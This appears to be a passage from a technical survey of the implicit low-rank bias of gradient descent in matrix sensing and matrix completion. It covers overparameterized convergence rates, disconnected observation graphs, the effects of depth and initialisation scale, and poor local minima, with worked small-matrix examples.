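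*Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies gradient descent that starts close to the target instead of from a small initialisation, with an added penalty that keeps the two factors balanced. The error falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, until it reaches a floor of order κν√(d/m). The proof needs at least κ²k²d measurements, up to a constant, which again rules out full width.

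The error depends on more than excess width. In *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, Shi and Ma (2026) measure a solution's sensitivity by how far it moves per unit of noise. Greater width generally makes solutions more sensitive, but two solutions of the same width can differ substantially. Steering training towards less sensitive solutions reduced this movement by 18 to 29% on standard random measurements without making the recovery less accurate.

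### Why extra columns slow convergence

Close to the target, gradient descent on a factorisation of width exactly r converges linearly, meaning each step removes a fixed fraction of the error. One extra column can make it much slower. Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang (2021), in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, show this with a 2×2 target with 1 in the top left entry and 0 elsewhere. Let U be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ξ, so the error in W is ξ². Gradient descent changes ξ to ξ − cξ³, where c is proportional to the step size. As ξ shrinks, so does the fraction removed at each step. After t steps the error is about 1/(2ct), so each further digit of accuracy takes ten times as many steps as the last.

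Small initialisation mostly avoids this delay because the excess direction begins with ξ² = α, so its error is already small. The signal converges linearly, and progress slows only once the signal's error is comparable to the excess. This is consistent with Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's theorem, in which the number of steps grows with log(1/α), and with the sudden slowing late in their experiments. A spectral start with too many columns does not avoid the delay in this way if the extra columns begin at a substantial size.

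With two separate factors, imbalance can restore linear convergence. If an excess direction has weight a in one layer and b in the other, and its target is zero, the product ab eventually decays exponentially at the rate |a² − b²|, because a² − b² stays constant. When the weights are exactly balanced, this rate is zero and ab decays only as 1/t. Chen and colleagues credit Xiong and colleagues with a general theorem of this kind, in which the speed depends on the starting weights. Small random weights are only slightly imbalanced, so their exponential decay is slow.

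Zhang and colleagues speed up training by multiplying the gradient by (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹, adjusting λ to the current error. This enlarges the steps in directions where U is small. They prove that it restores linear convergence near the target at a rate that does not depend on κ.

### Matrix completion

None of these theorems applies to matrix completion, where each measurement reveals a single entry, because RIP fails. The first phase can still work if the observed positions are random and W* is incoherent, since the matrix of observed entries, suitably rescaled, is then close to W* in spectral norm. The rest of training is harder to analyse. RIP would cover every W that training reaches, because it applies to all low-rank matrices at once. Without it, one has to prove that W stays incoherent, even though each step depends on which entries were observed.

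One solution is to enforce incoherence. *Harnessing Structures in Big Data via Guaranteed Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2018) describes a guarantee for gradient descent that starts from the r leading singular vectors of the observed table and projects the factors back to incoherent ones at every step. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of steps proportional to r·log(1/ε). The method uses the true rank and alters the training procedure, so the guarantee provides little evidence about implicit bias.

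Two later results need neither the projection nor a spectral start. Daesung Kim and Hye Won Chung proved in 2023 that gradient descent from small random weights completes symmetric rank-1 matrices. Training itself prevents any entry from becoming much larger than the others. In 2024, Jianhao Ma and Salar Fattahi extended the guarantee to higher-rank symmetric targets with no negative eigenvalues, even when the factorisation has many more columns than r. Their result requires a number of observed entries that is nearly linear in d but grows with a high power of r. As in the RIP theorems, smaller starting weights give a smaller final error. Both results assume an incoherent target and randomly positioned observed entries.

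As in completion, RIP fails for two-layer networks with a quadratic activation, whose outputs amount to measurements of the form xxᵀ for random vectors x. Li, Ma and Zhang also study this case, and they had to modify gradient descent to prove recovery. Their proof requires on the order of dr⁵κ⁶ measurements, up to logarithms, and they expect the dependence on r to be loose.

### Depth 3 and above

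In simulations, deeper factorisations need fewer measurements. Chou and colleagues recovered 20×20 matrices of rank 2 from Gaussian measurements, using gradient flow from small multiples of the identity. At depths 3 and 4, recovery succeeded with little more than the minimum of 76 measurements. Depth 2 needed clearly more, though fewer than the 400 entries in the matrix.

Part of the difference may come from the starting size. With fewer measurements, the disagreement E is larger, and the pulls on unwanted directions are closer in size to the pulls on wanted ones. Suppose the pull on an unwanted direction is 80% of the pull on a wanted one, and both singular values start at 10⁻⁶. When the wanted singular value reaches 1, the earlier calculation for constant pulls puts the unwanted one at 0.063 at depth 2 and 0.0001 at depth 3. A smaller α would reduce the error at depth 2, so the advantage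 of depth could narrow as α → 0. If every depth used the same scale for each factor, the deeper products also started smaller.

The simulation cannot show whether the number of measurements needed grows like r or r². At rank 2 and d = 20, r²d is 80 and r(2d − r) is 76, so the two formulas give nearly the same number. Distinguishing them would require targets of several ranks at a fixed d.

Chou and colleagues list extending the RIP theorems to depth 3 and above as an open problem. The proof for depth 2 relies from its first step on power iteration, which is not available at greater depth. The first phase of deep greedy learning has been proved for an identity initialisation, but even in that case a recovery guarantee would also have to control the later phases with a limited number of measurements.

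## Disconnected observations: where greedy learning misses the lowest rank

In matrix completion, the result of training depends on the positions of the observed entries as well as their number. If the entries fall into groups that share no row or column, a depth-2 factorisation solves a separate problem for each group. It can then end at rank 2 or more even though a rank-1 matrix fits every observed entry, and starting from smaller weights does not help. Deeper factorisations usually avoid this failure because the groups share the inner layers.

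### The graph of observed entries

Draw a point for each row and each column, and join row i to column j if entry (i, j) is observed. Bai and colleagues call the observations connected if this graph forms a single piece, leaving out any row or column with no observed entries. Three of their examples differ by one entry at a time:

```
M1            M2            M3

1  2  ?       1  2  ?       1  2  ?
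3  ?  ?       3  4  ?       3  4  ?
?  ?  5       ?  ?  5       6  ?  5
```

With r for rows and c for columns, their graphs are:

```
M1    r2 -- c1 -- r1 -- c2        r3 -- c3

M2    r2 -- c1                    r3 -- c3
      |     |
      c2 -- r1

M3    r2 -- c1 -- r3 -- c3
      |     |
      c2 -- r1
```

M1 and M2 are disconnected because the 5 shares no row or column with any other observed entry. In M3, the 6 links the 5 to the other observed entries.

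Disconnection also limits what any method can recover. If the target is a rank-1 matrix uvᵀ with no zero entries, doubling the entries of u in one piece and halving the entries of v in that piece leaves every observed entry unchanged, but changes the entries that link the piece to the others. The observed entries therefore don't determine the target, even among rank-1 matrices. A separate question is whether training finds any of the lowest-rank fits.

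### Two diagonal entries

The simplest disconnected problem is a 2×2 matrix with only its diagonal entries, s₁ and s₂, observed. If both are positive, many rank-1 matrices fit the observations, including the one whose off-diagonal entries are both √(s₁s₂).

In a depth-2 factorisation W = W₂W₁, let aᵢ be the i-th row of W₂ and bⱼ the j-th column of W₁, so that Wᵢⱼ = aᵢ·bⱼ. Let ρᵢⱼ be the observed value minus the current Wᵢⱼ. Gradient flow is then

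daᵢ/dt = Σⱼ ρᵢⱼbⱼ and dbⱼ/dt = Σᵢ ρᵢⱼaᵢ

where the sums cover only observed entries. A row vector thus responds only to the column vectors with which it shares an observed entry, and the same holds for column vectors. Each piece of the graph evolves as if the others did not exist.

In the diagonal problem, a₁ interacts only with b₁, and a₂ only with b₂. Adding and subtracting the two equations for a pair gives

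d(aᵢ + bᵢ)/dt = ρᵢᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ) and d(aᵢ − bᵢ)/dt = −ρᵢᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

The sum grows without changing direction, while the difference shrinks. In the limit α → 0, aᵢ and bᵢ become the same vector of length √sᵢ, pointing where their sum pointed at the start. The missing entries therefore end at

W₁₂ = W₂₁ = √(s₁s₂)·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two initial sums, a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂.

The determinant is s₁s₂ sin²θ, so the result has rank 1 only if the two sums are exactly parallel, which has probability zero for random weights. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not help, because it leaves θ unchanged. With two hidden neurons and Gaussian weights, |cos θ| exceeds 0.99 in only 9% of initialisations. A wider hidden layer makes nearly parallel sums even less likely, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. At width 100, |cos θ| is typically about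 0.1. Shin and Yun give an exact formula for any α that covers every pattern with at most one observed entry in each row and column.

A preference for small nuclear norm does not explain this failure. The limiting matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is its trace, s₁ + s₂, for every θ. No fit can have a smaller nuclear norm, but the rank-1 fit with √(s₁s₂) in both unobserved entries has the same one. That rank-1 fit therefore minimises both rank and nuclear norm, yet training does not reach it.

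### Where the greedy theorem stops applying

Greedy low-rank learning (GLRL), the algorithm from *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, also reaches a rank-2 matrix here, but a different one. If s₁ is larger than s₂, it fits s₁ first and then adds a new column to fit s₂. The new column uses a separate hidden direction, so the two vectors are perpendicular and GLRL fills both missing entries with zeros.

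Gradient flow also passes close to GLRL's first stopping point, the diagonal matrix with entries s₁ and 0. By then, a₂ and b₂ are still tiny but already have a direction, which is generally not perpendicular to a₁. They grow at the same rate in every hidden direction, so their angle to a₁ persists until s₂ is fitted.

Bai and colleagues point out that one premise of the conditional theorem fails because, as in the earlier example with commuting measurements, the stopping point is not locally optimal among matrices of its rank. The nearby rank-1 matrix zzᵀ with z = (√s₁, ε) also fits s₁ and comes closer to s₂. The premise of alignment on arrival fails too. If a₂ and b₂ have length δ when the flow arrives, the off-diagonal error is of order δ, while the error along the direction that GLRL adds next is only of order δ². When s₁ = s₂, there is also no eigenvalue gap. Bai and colleagues tried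 this case with both entries equal to 2, and the two singular values grew together.

They saw the same difference from GLRL on a larger problem:

```
1  ?  3
?  5  ?
3  ?  9
```

The four corners form one piece and the 5 forms another. Gradient descent from small random weights fitted the corners first, reaching a plateau at rank 1, and then fitted the 5, ending at rank 2. With smaller initial weights, the results became symmetric but still varied between random seeds. GLRL reached the same plateau but then filled the gaps with zeros. The calculation for two diagonal entries explains the variation. The corners form a rank-1 block with singular value 10, so the gaps in the top and bottom rows should be √5·cos θ and 3√5·cos θ, where θ is random for each seed.

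### One invariant set for each piece

Bai and colleagues explain these paths with invariant manifolds, sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is inside. If all the vectors aᵢ and bⱼ lie in one k-dimensional subspace of the hidden layer, they stay there, because each vector's velocity is a linear combination of the others. The product then has rank at most k. These sets exist for any data and are nested, with rank-1 sets inside rank-2 sets and so on. Training from small weights moves close to one set, then leaves it for the next.

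When the observations are disconnected, each of these sets contains smaller invariant sets in which only one piece has non-zero vectors. The flow moves away from zero close to one of these smaller sets, usually the one for the piece whose observed entries have the largest singular value. It then reaches the best fit to that piece alone, even though another matrix of the same rank might fit all the data.

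The rank still rises one step at a time. Bai and colleagues consider the flow from a critical point plus a small random displacement. They assume that the matrix of residuals has a unique largest singular value, and that the critical point has no second-order downhill direction within its own invariant set, which may be one of the smaller ones. Under these conditions, they prove that the flow enters a set of the next higher rank as the displacement shrinks to zero. Their result covers disconnected data, where the GLRL theorem does not apply. Like that theorem, however, it does not show that the flow arrives at the critical point in a suitably random way. It also does not establish whether the next critical point will be the best of its rank.

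### What training finds on small matrices

Because the pieces separate, we can predict the results for M1 and M2. In M1, the piece with entries 1, 2 and 3 is the earlier 2×2 problem with one missing entry, which training fills in with 6, giving the piece rank 1. The 5 uses another hidden direction, so the total rank is 2, although a rank-1 matrix fits all four observed entries. In M2, the observed block has rank 2 and the 5 raises the total to 3, although a rank-2 matrix would fit.

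| Matrix | Pieces | Lowest rank that fits | Rank at depth 2 as α → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| M2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| M3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, training missed the lowest rank on M1 and M2 but reached it on M3. Adding the observed 6 to M2 therefore lowers the rank of the result, even though the extra entry makes the data harder to fit.

They then tried every pattern of observed entries in a 3×3 matrix, counting patterns as the same if they differ only by reordering rows or columns or by transposing the matrix. Training found the lowest rank for all the connected patterns on their list and for none of the disconnected ones. The list has 23 patterns, 17 of them connected. (There are actually 25. The two missing ones are connected patterns with five entries.)

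In another test, they fixed a rank-1 3×3 matrix and trained on each of the nine disconnected sets of five entries. All nine runs ended at rank 2. Each set consists of a 2×2 block and the one entry that shares no row or column with it, so the nine are the same pattern in different positions. The test shows that the failure persists for different observed values, but only for one kind of graph.

The test on 10×10 rank-1 matrices described earlier used two connected patterns of observed entries and one disconnected pattern. One connected pattern consisted of the first row and first column, and the other zigzagged across the matrix. The disconnected pattern had one group of entries in the top left and another in the bottom right. Its reconstruction error was much larger, but no method could have recovered those targets from disconnected data, so the error is weak evidence about gradient descent.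 The runs in which the rank of the result was measured are better evidence.

### When every piece is fully observed

Bai and colleagues prove that depth-2 training minimises the nuclear norm when the observations are disconnected and each piece is a completely observed block, as in M2. They assume that training from αW₀, for a full-rank W₀, has a limit as α → 0 and that this limit fits the data.

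The proof reduces the problem to diagonal observations. Rotating the rows and columns of each block using its singular value decomposition makes the block diagonal. These rotations don't change the gradient flow or the nuclear norm. Each singular value then grows as s₁ and s₂ did above, and its row and column vectors become equal. The whole product is therefore symmetric with no negative eigenvalues in the rotated coordinates, and its nuclear norm is the sum of all the blocks' singular values. No fit has a smaller nuclear norm, because the nuclear norm of a matrix is at least the sum of the nuclear norms of its diagonal blocks.

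For M2, the block with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has nuclear norm 5.83, so the minimum nuclear norm is 10.83, and training reaches it. The commuting theorem does not cover this example because the measurements do not commute.

M1 shows why the blocks must be complete. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm, 10, has 1 in the gap beside the 2 and 3, and zeros in the other gaps. Training puts 6 in that gap instead, which gives a nuclear norm of about 12.07. Training therefore minimises neither the rank nor the nuclear norm of the whole matrix.

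### How secure is the rule for connected patterns?

The evidence that training finds the lowest rank on connected patterns is empirical and comes mostly from very small matrices. Besides the 3×3 patterns, Bai and colleagues tried random 4×4 targets of rank 1, 2 and 3. For each rank, they set the number of observed entries to the target's degrees of freedom, one fewer and one more, and chose the positions at random ten times for each number. Training found the lowest rank whenever the pattern was connected. They also ran one connected and one disconnected problem on 20×20 matrices of rank 2, and training found the lowest rank only on the connected one.

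On 4×4 matrices with 15 observed entries, the loss fell in steps, and the matrix at each plateau was very close to the best fit of its rank. The paper's theorem on minimum rank assumes this behaviour. If training reaches the optimum at each rank in turn, and the limit fits the data, then the limit has the lowest possible rank. This follows almost directly, because the first rank at which the optimum fits the data is by definition the lowest. The theorem does not use connectedness, and the paper leaves open why connected data should lead training to the optimum at each rank.

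Shin and Yun prove a more specific result for a simple connected pattern, a 2×2 matrix with only its first column observed. If depth-2 training fits both entries, the rows of W₂ end up nearly parallel, which makes the product nearly rank 1. The fraction of each row's squared length that is perpendicular to their shared direction is at most proportional to the squared size of the initial W₂. Unlike the limit theorems, this bound holds for initial weights of any given size.

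Connectedness also does not say how small the weights must be. Bai and colleagues compared the 2×2 problem with entries 1, 2 and 3 to one in which 20 replaces the 3:

```
1   2        1   2
3   ?       20   ?
```

In the first problem, weights with a variance of about 10⁻⁷ were small enough to give nearly rank 1. The second needed a far smaller variance, and its second singular value dropped sharply at 10⁻⁸³. In that problem, the entry 1 is the only link between the 2 and the 20, and without it the pattern would be disconnected. A connected problem can therefore behave like a disconnected one at any practical α if the linking entry is small compared with the entries it joins.

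Random sampling rarely produces disconnected data unless entries are very scarce. With 2,000 random entries of a 100×100 matrix, the chance that some row or column has no observed entry is about 4 in 100 million, and a separate group is even less likely. Disconnection matters more when observations follow a pattern, as when two groups of users have rated entirely different films.

### Inner layers connect the pieces

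At depth 3, entry (i, j) of the product is row i of W₃ times W₂ times column j of W₁. All of W₂ contributes to every entry, so training on an error in one piece changes weights that the other pieces also use.

Shin and Yun make this precise with the gradients of the product's entries with respect to the weights. If the gradients of two entries are perpendicular, a small step to correct one leaves the other unchanged. They call the dynamics decoupled if the observed entries can be divided into groups whose gradients remain perpendicular throughout training. At depth 2, two entries that share neither a row nor a column always have perpendicular gradients. At depth 3, the gradients with respect to W₂ have inner product

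(W₃W₃ᵀ)ᵢₚ · (W₁ᵀW₁)ⱼ_q

for entries (i, j) and (p, q), which is generally not zero. They prove that independent random weights from any continuous distribution give coupled dynamics with probability 1 at depth 3 and above, whatever the pattern.

Starting every layer at a multiple of the identity is an exception. If only diagonal entries are observed, the layers then stay diagonal, and the network learns each diagonal entry independently at every depth.

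Coupling alone does not imply low rank, but one symmetric case can be solved. Let both observed diagonal entries be 1. Start every factor at the same matrix, with α^(1/L) on the diagonal and 1/m times as much off it, for some m above 1. The product then always has the form

```
x  y
y  x
```

with singular values σ₁ = x + y and σ₂ = x − y. The gradient of the loss is x − 1 times the identity, so both singular values feel the same pull, 1 − x, and the growth law determines how they separate. Training ends at x = 1, where they add up to 2.

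At depth 2, equal pulls preserve the ratio of the singular values, so σ₁/σ₂ stays at ((m + 1)/(m − 1))² for every α. At depth 3 and above, the growth law instead preserves the difference

σ₂^(−(1−2/L)) − σ₁^(−(1−2/L))

whose initial value is proportional to α^(−(1−2/L)). As α goes to zero, this difference grows without bound, so σ₂ must end at zero. The result approaches the rank-1 matrix with a 1 in every position. The table gives the final value of σ₂:

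| Off-diagonal entries of each factor, relative to the diagonal | Depth 2, any α | Depth 3, α = 10⁻³ | Depth 3, α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.00011 |
| 1/100 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.046 |
| 0 (identity start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shin and Yun prove this for matrices of any size with two or more fully observed diagonal blocks of equal size, when all the observed entries are the same positive number. At depth 3 or more, the stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value) goes to 1 as α → 0. At depth 2, it does not depend on α and is close to the number of blocks for large m.

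This settles, for one family of starts, a problem that Menon posed in *The geometry of the deep linear network* (2024). In simulations with the two diagonal entries equal to 1, the results had clustered around the all-ones matrix, and Menon asked for a proof that suitable starts converge to rank 1. He also asked whether some starts lead to other fits. The identity start does, since it ends at the identity matrix.

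### Unequal entries and random weights

The theorem relies on equal observed values, which keep the two pulls equal. A rough calculation at depth 3 suggests why training should also reach a low-rank solution when s₁ is larger than s₂. Suppose training has fitted s₁ through one direction of the inner layer. The weight in that direction is now about s₁^(1/3), while the outer weights for the second row and column still have some small size δ. Through the existing inner direction, these outer weights reinforce each other and grow exponentially at rate s₂·s₁^(1/3), so they become large after a time of order log(1/δ). Fitting s₂ through a new inner direction would require three small weights to grow together, which takes a time of order 1/δ. If δ is small, training therefore fits s₂ through the existing direction, and the product stays close to rank 1.

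A depth-2 network has no inner layer, so directions already in use have no such advantage. The deep version of GLRL would add a new direction for s₂ and end at a diagonal matrix of rank 2. On this problem, gradient flow from random weights should therefore reach a lower rank than the greedy algorithm meant to describe it.

Experiments support this. Shin and Yun generated random 2×2 matrices of rank 1, observed only their diagonals, and averaged 300 trials with Gaussian initial weights for each setting. They kept the initial scale of the product about the same at every depth, which removes the complication in earlier comparisons. At depth 2, the effective rank stayed high however small the initial scale was. At depths 3 to 5, it approached 1 as the initial scale shrank. They found the same contrast when they ran all 23 of the 3×3 patterns, again with rank-1 targets. On a 5×5 matrix with diagonal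 entries 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, deeper networks again reached a lower stable rank, except with identity initialisation. The diagonal-only simulations by Cohen and colleagues described earlier are consistent with these results.

No theorem yet covers random weights or unequal entries. The experiments on disconnected patterns also mostly use problems that a rank-1 matrix can solve, so they provide less evidence about cases like M2, where the lowest possible rank is 2.

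### Training on fewer entries first

Disconnected observations can still affect the result after more data arrive. Suppose a depth-2 network trains from the identity start on a 2×2 matrix where only the two diagonal entries are observed, both equal to s, and ends at s times the identity. Training then resumes with a third observed entry, c > 0, in the top right corner. The observations are now connected, and the only rank-1 fit has s²/c in the bottom left corner.

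Shin and Yun prove that the network does not find the rank-1 completion. The loss falls exponentially at rate 2s, so training ends before the weights have moved far, and the missing bottom left entry is negative throughout. The stable rank of the result is at least 1 + e^(−8c/s). With s = 1 and c = 0.1, the missing entry would have to be 10 for rank 1, but it ends below zero, and the stable rank is at least 1.45. With c = 0.5 the bound is only 1.02, so it is much weaker when the new entry c is large.

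A second theorem covers larger matrices. If a depth-2 network already fits the enlarged data well enough when training resumes, the loss again falls exponentially and the stable rank of the factors hardly changes. In one example, a network initialised at the identity first learns the diagonal of a rank-1 d×d matrix, and then every entry above the diagonal is added to the training data. At d = 100, the stable rank of each factor remains at least 94. The example is extreme because the new entries are at most about 1/d times as large as the diagonal ones, so fitting them requires little change to the weights.

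Shin and Yun also trained networks on 2,000 random entries of a 100×100 matrix of rank 5, then added 1,000 more entries and continued training. They compared these networks with new ones trained on all 3,000 entries from the start. At depth 2, the networks trained in two stages had more trouble reaching low rank than the new ones. Deeper networks had already found lower-rank solutions in the first stage, and the additional training did not raise the rank much.

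Disconnection is unlikely to explain the depth-2 result in this experiment, because 2,000 random entries of a matrix this size almost certainly form a connected pattern. The more general part of the explanation still applies. Weights that are already large and fit most of the data need only small changes, so they keep their rank.

The effect of depth is also disputed. In 2024, Michael Kleinman and colleagues reported this loss of adaptability in matrix completion and found that greater depth made it worse. They trained for a fixed number of steps, whereas Shin and Yun continued each stage until the loss fell below a threshold. Deep networks learn slowly at first when their weights start small, so training for a fixed number of steps may stop before they converge.

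## What the greedy account assumes about initialisation and training

The greedy account describes gradient flow from vanishingly small weights, with no penalty term and no noise. Actual training starts from weights of a fixed, nonzero size and takes finite steps, often on random subsets of the data and with a penalty on large weights. These differences can change the rank of the learned matrix even when the observations are connected.

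### How small the weights must be

Suppose a rank-1 matrix fits all the measurements, and the product starts at α times the identity. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of −G at W = 0. At depth 2, the leading eigenvalue of the product takes a time of about log(1/α)/(2μ₁) to become large enough to fit the data. By then the second has grown to about

α·e^(2μ₂t) = α^(1−μ₂/μ₁)

and it stops there if the residuals have gone. With μ₂/μ₁ = 0.9, even α = 10⁻¹⁰ leaves about 0.1. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* offers this rate as an intuition and does not prove it.

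For depth 3 and above, the earlier theorem on deep greedy learning shows that gradient flow from an identity initialisation passes within a distance of order α of the rank-1 fit.

The constant omitted from "order α" grows as the eigenvalue gap closes. By the earlier calculation for constant pulls, it is about (1 − μ₂/μ₁)^(−L/(L−2)), which is 1,000 at depth 3 and 100 at depth 4 when μ₂/μ₁ is 0.9. The table uses that ratio and gives waiting times in units of 1/μ₁.

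| Depth | Left over at α = 10⁻¹⁰ | Wait at α = 10⁻¹⁰ | α that leaves about 0.001 | Wait at that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 12 | 10⁻³⁰ | 35 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 2,150 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 160 |

At a fixed initialisation scale α, deeper networks get much closer to a low-rank solution but take far longer to train. If α is instead chosen for each depth so that the networks get equally close, their training times are more similar, and the main benefit of depth is that α need not be extremely small. In experiments by Li, Luo and Lyu on rank-3 targets, deeper networks found low-rank solutions from an initialisation scale of about 0.001, while depth-2 networks needed a much smaller one.

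They also measured the leftover throughout training on the 20×20 matrix used to test greedy learning. At each moment they found the greedy algorithm's nearest stopping point, of rank r, and summed the squares of all the singular values beyond the (r+1)-th. Depth-2 networks again needed a much smaller initialisation than depth-3 and depth-4 networks to keep this sum small.

The wait is also less predictable in deeper networks. Doubling the initial size of the leading direction shortens the depth-2 wait by a fixed amount, log 2/(2μ₁), but shortens the depth-3 wait by a fifth of its length. This may be why, at a scale of 10⁻⁷, the loss of the deeper networks fell at very different times for different random seeds.

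Li, Luo and Lyu avoided much of this training time at depths 3 and 4 by using adaptive step sizes. Each step uses the same step size for all the weights, so in the limit of small steps the weights still follow the path of gradient flow, but faster.

Higher-rank targets make the scale problem worse at depth 2. According to Li, Luo and Lyu, each phase raises the leftover to some power below 1. If the ratio is 0.9 in two successive phases, a start at 10⁻¹⁰ could leave 0.1 after the first phase and 0.8 after the second. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the first phase's leftover spreads over all the directions that compete in the second. With every entry observed, the directions never change and the leftover after the second phase would still be about 0.1.

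### Large and lopsided starts

Whether an initialisation counts as small also depends on the width of the hidden layers. Jacot and colleagues draw Gaussian weights with variance w^(−γ), where w is the width, and let w grow while the size of the matrix stays fixed. If γ is above 1, the starting weights are close to a saddle and far from any perfect fit. If γ is below 1, they are far from every saddle and so close to a perfect fit that training only has to move them a short way. The product then changes as if gradient descent acted directly on its entries, so the bias towards low rank disappears.

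One experiment varied the initialisation scale when recovering a 30×30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries, averaging over seven random seeds. Large initialisations gave solutions of nearly full rank, with error about equal to or worse than that of predicting zero everywhere. With small initialisations, the error approached zero. The change between the two outcomes became sharper as the network width grew.

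A small initial product is not enough if one of the factors is large. Suppose a depth-2 network for the earlier 2×2 problem, with rows (1, 2) and (3, ?), starts with W₂ equal to 10 times the identity and W₁ equal to zero. The product starts at zero. W₂ hardly moves, because its gradient contains the small factor W₁, while W₁ moves along −10·G. The product therefore follows −100·G, which is direct descent on the entries at a hundred times the speed. The missing entry ends at about 0.0004, whereas a rank-1 matrix would need 6 there.

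This start is extremely unbalanced. Imbalance matters much less when every factor is small, and Jacot and colleagues explain why. Gradient flow conserves imbalance, and the saddle at zero has none. Each path in their conjectured chain begins where the previous one ended, so every path and saddle in the chain must be balanced, even though the random starts used to approach it almost never are. When α is positive, though, a small imbalance can still let a singular value pass through zero, as it did in the problem that Razin and Cohen studied.

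### Starts of low rank

The usual theory assumes a small, full-rank initialisation. In *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing*, Eftekhari and Zygalakis (2021) studied low-rank initialisations instead. They generated a symmetric 30×30 target of rank 2 with trace 1 and took 240 Gaussian measurements of it, about half as many as it has independent entries. They then trained W = UUᵀ from low-rank and high-rank initialisations at three scales, with three trials each.

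| Initial Frobenius norm of U | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Low-rank starts recovered the target slightly better |
| 1 | Low-rank starts did considerably better, and high-rank starts showed no clear tendency towards the target |
| 1,000 | Both had large errors, with smaller ones for low-rank starts |

They also prove a recovery theorem that does not require the initialisation to approach zero. Gradient flow from a rank-k U(0) converges exactly to the target when k is at least the target's rank, m is at least of order kd log d, the largest singular value of U(0) is no larger than that of a factor of the target, and the initial loss is not too large.

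The rank of U never changes under gradient flow, because the flow multiplies U(0) on the left by an invertible matrix. If U(0) has rank k, rotating the hidden layer leaves only k non-zero columns, and the others stay at zero throughout training. A low-rank start is therefore equivalent to a narrow factorisation, so the theorem is closer to an explicit limit on rank than to an implicit bias. If the theorem's unknown constant were 1, 240 measurements at d = 30 would allow a starting rank of only 2.

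The true rank is usually unknown, so as a rule of thumb Eftekhari and Zygalakis propose starting from a random matrix and, if the training loss falls too rapidly, restarting with a lower rank and a smaller norm. This is sensible because a rapid fall suggests that training has skipped the slow early phase in which the leading directions separate from the others.

### Equal eigenvalues and later phases

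All the theorems on the first greedy phase require a unique largest eigenvalue, or singular value, of −G at zero. Suppose instead that the top two eigenvalues both equal μ, and let P be the projection onto the plane spanned by their eigenvectors. At depth 2, the product then leaves zero as

W(t) ≈ e^(2μt)·P W(0) P

This matrix generally has rank 2, and the ratio of its two eigenvalues depends on W(0) but not on α. Different initialisations therefore lead to different paths, however small α is, and the greedy algorithm has no unique direction to add.

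Training still recovers the target despite the tie if the target itself has two equal eigenvalues and there are enough measurements to determine it, as in the recovery proof of Stöger and Soltanolkotabi. The result can be wrong when a matrix of lower rank would also fit the measurements, as in the earlier problem with two equal diagonal entries.

Networks of depth 3 or more can break a tie by amplifying differences in the starting values. Suppose the two eigenvalues of the product within the plane start at α and 1.1α and are subject to the same constant pull. At depth 2, their ratio stays at 1.1. At depth 3, the smaller one is still only about 33,000α when the larger one becomes large, which is 0.0000033 for α = 10⁻¹⁰. The rank therefore rises by one at first, in a direction determined by the random initialisation. This calculation assumes constant pulls and is not a theorem.

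At these depths, every phase after the first is still conjectural, even with a clear eigenvalue gap.

### A near-tie on connected entries

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble at any practical α. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, study this problem:

```
1   ?
ε   1
```

The observations are connected, and the missing entry is 1/ε in the only rank-1 completion. For ε = 0.1 that entry is 10, while the singular values of −G at zero are 1.05 and 0.95, a ratio of 0.90. Depth-2 gradient flow does reach the rank-1 completion as α → 0, for the same reason as in the earlier 2×2 problem with positive entries. But at α = 10⁻¹⁰ the second singular value is already about 0.1 when the first becomes large, and it keeps growing while the missing entry is still far from 10.

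Wang and Jacot trained networks of depth 3 and above on this problem with a penalty on the squared weights. When ε was small, gradient descent almost always ended at rank 2, with a small value in the gap. Recovery therefore failed even though the observed entries were connected. This does not contradict the greedy limit, because the penalty changes the loss and the weights did not start vanishingly small.

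### Poor local minima and computational hardness

The greedy algorithm fits the data with a limited number of columns in each round, and such a fit can stop at a poor local minimum. Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems*, construct rank-1 problems in which this happens almost every time. Their construction includes problems like this one:

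```
1     0.1    ?
0.1   0.01   0.1
?     0.1    1
```

The target is xxᵀ with x = (1, 0.1, 1), so both unobserved entries should be 1. When the factor has a single column, the loss also has a local minimum at x = (1, 0, −1), which fits the two large observed entries exactly, misses the small ones, and sets the unobserved entries to −1. To reach the target from there, the last coordinate would have to pass through zero, which raises the loss.

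In the d×d version, the observed entries are the diagonal and its immediate neighbours, and the entries of x alternate between values near 1 and values near 0. The small values leave the relative signs of the large ones almost undetermined. When d is even, this creates at least 2^(d/2) − 2 poor local minima, which is 1,022 for d = 20. Yalcin and colleagues prove that most gradient methods fail from a random start with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows. Yet the solution is unique, and an algorithm that works along the graph of observed entries finds it quickly.

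Observing more entries does not always remove poor local minima. One matrix completion problem has none at first but acquires exponentially many when further entries are observed, and another still has some when all but two entries are known.

Full width removes the difficulty in the 3×3 example. A matrix without negative eigenvalues must satisfy W₁₂² ≤ W₁₁W₂₂. Here the two sides are equal, so the first two rows must be proportional, and the same holds for the last two. The target is therefore the only completion without negative eigenvalues, and a full-width factorisation W = UUᵀ that reaches zero loss must recover it. With a second column, the last row of U can reverse direction by rotating instead of passing through zero.

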